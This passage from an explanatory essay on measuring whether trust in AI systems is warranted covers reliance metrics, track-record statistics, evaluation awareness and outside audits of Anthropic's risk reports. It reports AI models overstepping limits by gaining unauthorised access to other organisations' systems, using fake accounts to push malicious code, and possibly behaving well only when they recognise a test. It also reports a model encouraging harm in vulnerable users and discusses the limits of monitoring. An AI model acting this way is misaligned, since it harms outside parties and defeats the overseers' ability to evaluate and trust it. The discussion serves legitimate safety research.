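| Someone who follows everything | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Ana and Ben both have a reliance rate of 80%, equal to the system's accuracy, but Ben makes 32 more mistakes than Ana and 12 more than someone who accepts all the advice without thinking. A researcher who compared only reliance rate with accuracy would call both users perfectly calibrated.

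### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate these cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the system's advice when it differs from their own judgment. Agreement doesn't count, because someone who would have given the same answer anyway isn't relying on the system. They then compare four scores:

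- R₀, the *baseline*, is the better of always following the system and never following it.
- R, the *benchmark*, is the best anyone could do by choosing case by case with the information available.
- Rₘ is the best anyone could do with the same reliance level as the person.
- B is the person's actual score.

The person's total shortfall, R − B, then splits into two parts, which Guo and colleagues scale by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two judgments:

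reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, R₀ is 80. Suppose that something in each case reveals whether the system is right, so that R is 100. Ana reaches 100 by following 80 pieces of advice. Ben also follows 80, so his reliance loss is 0. His discrimination loss is (100 − 68) / 20 = 1.6, because he follows the advice in the wrong cases.

Now suppose that nothing distinguishes the good advice from the bad. The best anyone can do is follow everything and score 80, and nobody who follows only 80 pieces of advice can expect more than 68. Ben behaves as before, but his whole shortfall of 12 now comes from relying too little on the advice. So even with a full record of someone's choices, a researcher can't tell what went wrong without knowing what information the person had.

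Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with a system's help. Explaining the system's answers didn't improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on the system more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the system less would therefore have done little good, because people needed help recognising which answers were likely to be wrong.

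In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants would have done better by always following the system, whichever type of explanation they were given, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding people's judgments to the system's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and the system could do better together than either alone.

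The framework clearly improves on raw reliance rates, but it needs a correct answer for each case and an agreed score for getting it right. An admission test supplies both. When a system chooses dinner, however, the score is how much the person values the meal, which the system is still trying to learn.

### A gap between two estimates

Another approach tries to measure calibration directly, while the person is using the system. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continually calculates

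gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

The estimates of trust and trustworthiness both run from 0 to 1. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set threshold counts as over-trust, and trust that falls short by more than the same threshold counts as under-trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, taking 144 recorded steps. A researcher sometimes introduced faults into the chatbot's answers without the participants' knowledge. These faults lowered the trustworthiness estimate in 25 cases, and in 16 of those the trust estimate didn't change.

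That would be worrying if the two estimates measured what their names suggest, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- Estimated trustworthiness began at 0.925 for everyone, because that was the language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Initial trust, taken from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in "under-trust" before anyone had typed a word.
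- After that, estimated trustworthiness changed only when the researcher recorded an event and judged how serious it was. Nobody measured the quality of the answers.
- About 85% of the weight in each update of the trust estimate came from whether the person accepted the answer, so it was largely a reliance rate.
- The questionnaire scored worries about privacy the wrong way round, so more worried people began with higher estimated trust.

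The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest, but those tasks set off the fewest alarms. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but partly because recording a correction automatically raised the trustworthiness estimate. Ding and colleagues identify most of these problems and present the study as a test of their design, not of its users. They conclude that nobody can tell from a single number whether the person or the estimate of the system is at fault.

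### Testing whether trust follows trustworthiness

Since warranted trust is a matter of cause and effect, Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for it with an experiment:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it or by secretly replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when a system's performance changes, the more of it was warranted. If people trust the food system just as much after half its orders start going wrong, something other than its performance must be keeping up their trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, developed unwarranted trust.

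The test is the best of these measures for judging whether trust is warranted, because trust that rests on a polished interface fails it. But its result applies only to the part of the contract that the researcher varied. If the researcher makes the food system deliver late and people's trust falls, their trust in its punctuality was warranted. If the researcher instead makes the system favour restaurants that pay a commission, while the meals remain pleasant and on time, people might trust it as much as before because they can't see the change. A system that controls what people see can produce the same result without a researcher's involvement.

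An experiment also has to last long enough for trust to respond to a change in the system. Someone may trust a system because an independent expert tests it every year. If the system gets worse in March, their trust won't fall until the next report, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon would wrongly class that trust as unwarranted. Researchers also have to keep other signals constant. Ding and colleagues did vary the quality of their chatbot, but participants could see the estimates of trust and trustworthiness on the screen, so a change in trust might have been a response to the display. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers typically measure the outcome of such experiments by how much people rely on the system, which raises the problem of Ana and Ben again.

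### When the benchmark moves

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection applies to every measure of calibration. Calibration compares perceived trustworthiness with actual trustworthiness, so it needs a stable standard for the latter. But an AI can change a person's beliefs, preferences or goals during the interaction, and these are part of the standard the person uses to judge it.

Their first example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's measurement of distance was well calibrated, but distance wasn't what mattered. The hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

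Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory to explain this. In a *small world*, people know all the options and possible outcomes, even if they don't know the probabilities. In a *large world*, they may not know what the options are or what they want to achieve. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful in small worlds. In large worlds, they argue, calibration reduces the decision to whether to follow the advice, and leaves out whether the person was asking the right question. They want AI tools to also help people structure a decision and choose a strategy, which might not involve relying on the AI.

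Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better mathematical formulation, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. They answer that this framework assumes known payoffs and an ideal benchmark, so it works only when someone has already settled what the decision is about. Jessica Hullman and colleagues make the related argument that studies that don't specify the decision in these terms can describe what people do but can't rigorously judge whether they did it well. Benk and Sokol respond that this would rule out judging the decisions that matter most. They also concede that their own proposal has a difficulty, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, however sensible the process behind it.

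Their paper is a short argument without an experiment, and it doesn't show how often AI systems shift people's standards in practice. But the objection is hard to avoid for systems that learn preferences. A researcher who met Bob after his feed had turned him into a conspiracy theorist would find that he trusts the feed and that it reliably shows him what he wants. His trust could look well calibrated by every measure in this section. It might even pass the causal test, since he would trust the feed less if it began to show him ordinary news.

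Choosing a different contract solves part of the problem. A researcher can test trust in the food system's honesty against a fixed standard, because whether it concealed a failed order doesn't depend on what the person has come to like. The promise to serve someone's preferences has no fixed standard if the system helped form those preferences. The researcher would have to compare the person with their earlier self, or with someone similar who never used the system, and then decide whose preferences count.

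## What evidence would justify trust

Suppose the food-ordering system has placed dinner, lunch and breakfast orders for nearly three years without a serious complaint, and the person is thinking of letting it manage their savings too. The case for doing so is that the system has earned their trust. This argument has five premises:

1. Behaviour reveals enough of what people want.
2. More observation corrects the system's errors.
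3. The system does not shape the behaviour it learns from.
4. The person sees enough of what the system does to object when it goes wrong.
5. Good conduct so far predicts good conduct later, when the system has more power.

There are general reasons to doubt the first four, but whether each of them holds for a particular system is partly a question of fact, and different evidence is relevant to each.

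| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Choices in varied circumstances, plus separate support for the assumed model of how the person chooses, which no record of choices can confirm |
| 2 | Falling error on choices that the system has not learned from, in situations that are new to it |
| 3 | A comparison with similar people whom the system did not influence, since a system can steer what it learns |
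| 4 | Faults that a researcher plants on purpose, to count how many the person notices |

The fifth premise is about conduct that nobody has observed yet. The usual evidence for it is a track record.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the system has placed 3,000 orders without a failure, defined as a specific error such as ordering food the person is allergic to. If each order fails independently with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 0.1%. For n orders without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

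At three orders a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about one failure a year. The person may accept that for meals but want something closer to one in a million for their savings. Showing a rate that low would take about 3 million trials without a failure, or more than 2,700 years of one person's orders. A developer with a million users could collect that many in a day, but the result would describe the average user.

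The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the person sees only part of what the system does, and so notices only one failure in ten, the same record puts an upper bound of 0.1% on noticed failures but about 1% on all failures. Planting faults can help researchers estimate the fraction that people notice. If people notice 10 out of 100 planted faults, the true fraction is probably between 5% and 18%, which puts the bound on all failures between 0.6% and 2%. This range is too low if the system's own failures are harder to notice than the planted ones.

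A company can miss failures even when it is searching for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling material for an outside evaluator. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

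Failures may also be concentrated among a few people, as with the model that learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If 2% of real users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 will include none of them 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). An evaluator needs 149 users to be 95% confident of including at least one, and must then recognise the harm in that person's conversations. Observing the same users for longer does not replace sampling more users. If 3,000 conversations with 30 people show no harm, as many as 9.5% of all users could still be vulnerable, at the same 95% confidence level.

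When a system keeps learning, its early orders came from what was in effect a different system. If the developer replaced the underlying model two months ago, only about 180 of the 3,000 orders are evidence about the current model, and the bound rises to 1.7%.

Counting failures also gives them all the same weight. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimate the cost of mistakes across 25,400 sessions with coding agents, and attribute 20% of the total cost to the costliest 1% of sessions. Two statistical curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the worst session would typically cost about $10,000 according to one curve and about $760,000 according to the other. A developer who trains away the common, cheap mistakes can therefore make misbehaviour rarer while the total harm goes up.

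### When the conditions change

All these bounds assume that future trials resemble past ones, but a system that has just gained control of someone's savings is in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much a system's past behaviour can reveal about what it will do in such a situation. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar setting and always makes the decision it expects to work best. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data and can see how well each decision turned out, but can't see the system's *world model*, its internal representation of what causes what.

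The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other 60%, so B is better overall.

Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. B may seem the obvious choice, since it always worked for patients with healthy blood pressure. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed theirs. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree completely about the familiar patients and disagree about the new ones:

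| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will prescribe B to the new patients, and a system with the second will prescribe A. Watching a system treat more of the familiar patients will never show which model it has.

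The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose A only if

share of all patients who had healthy blood pressure and whom B helped > share who had healthy blood pressure and whom A helped + share who did not have healthy blood pressure

The right-hand side counts A as succeeding for every patient not yet seen under the new condition, because A succeeds for all of them in some world model that fits the data. Here the inequality is 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. If 90% of the familiar patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, it would be 0.9 > 0.45 + 0.1, which is true. Prediction works better when the new condition was already common in the old data. If the condition never occurred, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so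 the observer can't rule out anything.

Three years of meal orders are at that extreme as evidence about managing savings. But the theorem describes a worst case, because it allows for every world model that fits the data, however strange. In ordinary life we use background knowledge to rule out most of these models. Someone who lends a neighbour their house key after years of lending them tools relies on what they know about people in general as well as on the returned tools. Similar knowledge about AI systems would help, but it has to come from somewhere other than the record.

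In another respect, the theorem is too optimistic, because it assumes the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve. A system that aims to serve the person and one that aims for high ratings will order the same dinners as long as good dinners are the easiest way to get high ratings. They may act differently once there is an easier way to influence the ratings.

A person can reduce the problem by extending a system's power gradually, for example by letting it pay one household bill before it pays them all. The system's record at each step is then partial evidence of how it will behave at the next. This doesn't work for powers that are all or nothing, such as the ability to prevent people from correcting the system.

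### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers simulate such situations to avoid risking real savings. A simulation is informative only if the system would do the same thing in reality. If a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, it may behave well only in tests.

This concern now affects judgments about leading models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with the conclusion. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which had missed some mild misbehaviour and which evaluation awareness might have weakened. In its March summary, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been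 in public use for weeks without a major incident.

When the tests were in doubt, the track record had to count for more. But in August Anthropic discovered a break-in that involved an early version of the same model and had happened before that review. The break-in occurred during a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. Still, it shows how little people may know about a model's conduct when they have to judge it.

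Later results have been just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect better behaviour outside tests.

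If a system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, none of them count. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the system recognises.

The evidence on whether models understand their own situation is mixed. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", the only one of their eight properties for which the balance of evidence was negative. However, their studies covered systems only up to mid-2025 and had trouble separating self-knowledge from memorised facts. A model may also need much less than full self-knowledge to notice that a scenario looks artificial.

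Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that is less cautious when it believes it is in a simulation can do real damage if it is wrong.

Cotra (2026) concludes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them.

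### Comparison groups and delayed judgments

To find out whether the system has changed the standard by which people judge it, researchers need to compare its users with people it has not influenced. Neither a track record nor a test can show this. A developer could randomly choose half of a group of volunteers to wait six months for the system, and survey both halves at the start and the end. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference between the groups would be an effect of the system.

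The researchers would have to look for large changes in a few people as well as a change in the average. Suppose the system moves 2% of users up by 50 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect anyone else, while people's answers also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting the change in the average with 80% probability would take about 3,900 people in each group. Comparing how many people moved up by more than 40 points would take only about 800 in each group. A trial that was too small, or that reported only averages, could easily miss serious harm to a few people.

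A difference between the groups also doesn't show that the system did anything wrong. A good poetry tutor and a conspiracy feed would both produce a difference, so someone would still have to ask whether people would have endorsed the method and the purpose. Comparison groups will get harder to find as assistants spread, because people waiting for one system may be using another.

Delayed judgments are easier to collect. The system's developer could ask people a month later whether they are glad they ate that way, instead of asking for a rating straight after dinner. This should expose clickbait and flattery, whose appeal fades. It works less well when people never discover the harm, as with the Claude users mentioned earlier who adopted false beliefs but still tended to rate the conversations favourably.

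Waiting to ask Bob whether he likes his feed would not help. The feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and after a year he would be even more pleased with it. A comparison group would at least show that people like him don't usually end up with such views unless they use the feed.

### Whether people can judge an update

Each update makes part of the old record irrelevant, so people need to be able to tell a good update from a bad one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The program then switched to whichever ready-made policy best matched all their corrections so far. Each participant went through this five times.

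One group received every update automatically. In 74% of cases, the update improved performance on the board where people had just made corrections, but it improved average performance across 18 different boards in only 65%. So even honest corrections to a system with no incentive to misuse them often failed to produce a better policy.

The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Some saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on a board where the policies' scores differed most. When an update was harmful overall, people who saw the same board again chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

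The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. People who saw the same board again felt more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. They were partly right, because they were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but they wrongly assumed that the improvement would carry over to other boards.

This suggests that after an update, the person should see how the food system handles the situations where the new version differs most from the old one, rather than a replay of last Thursday's dinner. But Solomon and colleagues chose the revealing board by using the true scoring rule, which they had taught to the participants, and nobody has such a rule for dinner. A developer could instead look for situations where the two versions act most differently, though these may not be the differences the person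 cares about. The system should not choose the demonstrations itself, because it could then earn approval by choosing flattering ones.

### Looking inside the system

The two medical systems in the earlier example can't be told apart by their behaviour, but their world models differ, so someone who could read those models could predict which treatment each system would choose. Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason for researchers to work on designing and inferring world models.

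Current methods fall well short of this. The detector described earlier was almost perfect on one model but did little better than chance on another, and researchers have no reliable labels for the failures that matter most here, those nobody has confirmed.

Inspection could still strengthen a track record. If a detector reliably catches 90% of failures where people notice only 10%, a clean record of 3,000 orders bounds the failure rate at about 0.11% instead of 1%. This improvement depends on the detector working as well on the system's real failures as it did on the examples used to test it. False alarms are manageable if someone can investigate them. Suppose the detector also flags 1% of good actions, and one action in 1,000 is a failure. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 good actions.

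### What a proof transfers

A mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, which a track record cannot do. The off-switch theorem, for example, holds for every belief a system might have about the value of an action, as long as the person always decides correctly and asking has no drawbacks. The proofs about uninfluenceable learning cover every policy the system could follow.

A proof applies to a real system only if the system and its surroundings meet the proof's assumptions, so anyone relying on the proof has to check them. This helps when the assumptions are easier to check than whether the system can be trusted. For example, an engineer may be able to verify that a small shutdown module works as specified, even if nobody can verify the large model it controls. A proof is much less helpful when its main assumption is that people's feedback is approximately rational,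 or that the system's starting beliefs include what the person really wants. Checking either of these requires observing people, with all the difficulties that involves.

### Outside audit

Most people can't carry out any of these investigations themselves, so they have to rely on the developer's account or on someone who has examined it. METR's October 2026 review is a good example of how much such an examination can deliver.

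The document under review, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It bases this partly on a version of the fifth premise, that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely in the present ones. The company also relies on its alignment tests and on safeguards such as monitoring. It acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

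Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They described the case as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

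The verdict is reassuring about July 2026, but it doesn't support the fifth premise. If a system is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, its good record is no reason to give it more power, and the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low, partly for a similar reason, the model's limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was low but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion.

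One can accept a company's conclusion that its model is trustworthy and still reject the argument for it. The company can be right about its current model and still have methods that wouldn't reveal when that conclusion had become wrong. Trust is warranted only if it would fall when the system became less trustworthy. An audit can help with this only if the auditor would discover the change and be free to report it.

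Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

When auditors get more access to a company, more of their evidence can end up secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to state which of them depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore tell which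 conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

These reviews deal with catastrophic risks and large AI developers, whereas an auditor of a personal assistant would need to know what the assistant offered, what it left out, how its users' preferences changed, and how those changes compare with changes in a group that had to wait for the assistant. Much of this information is private, so users would have to agree to share it, and those who agree may not be typical of the people the assistant affects most.
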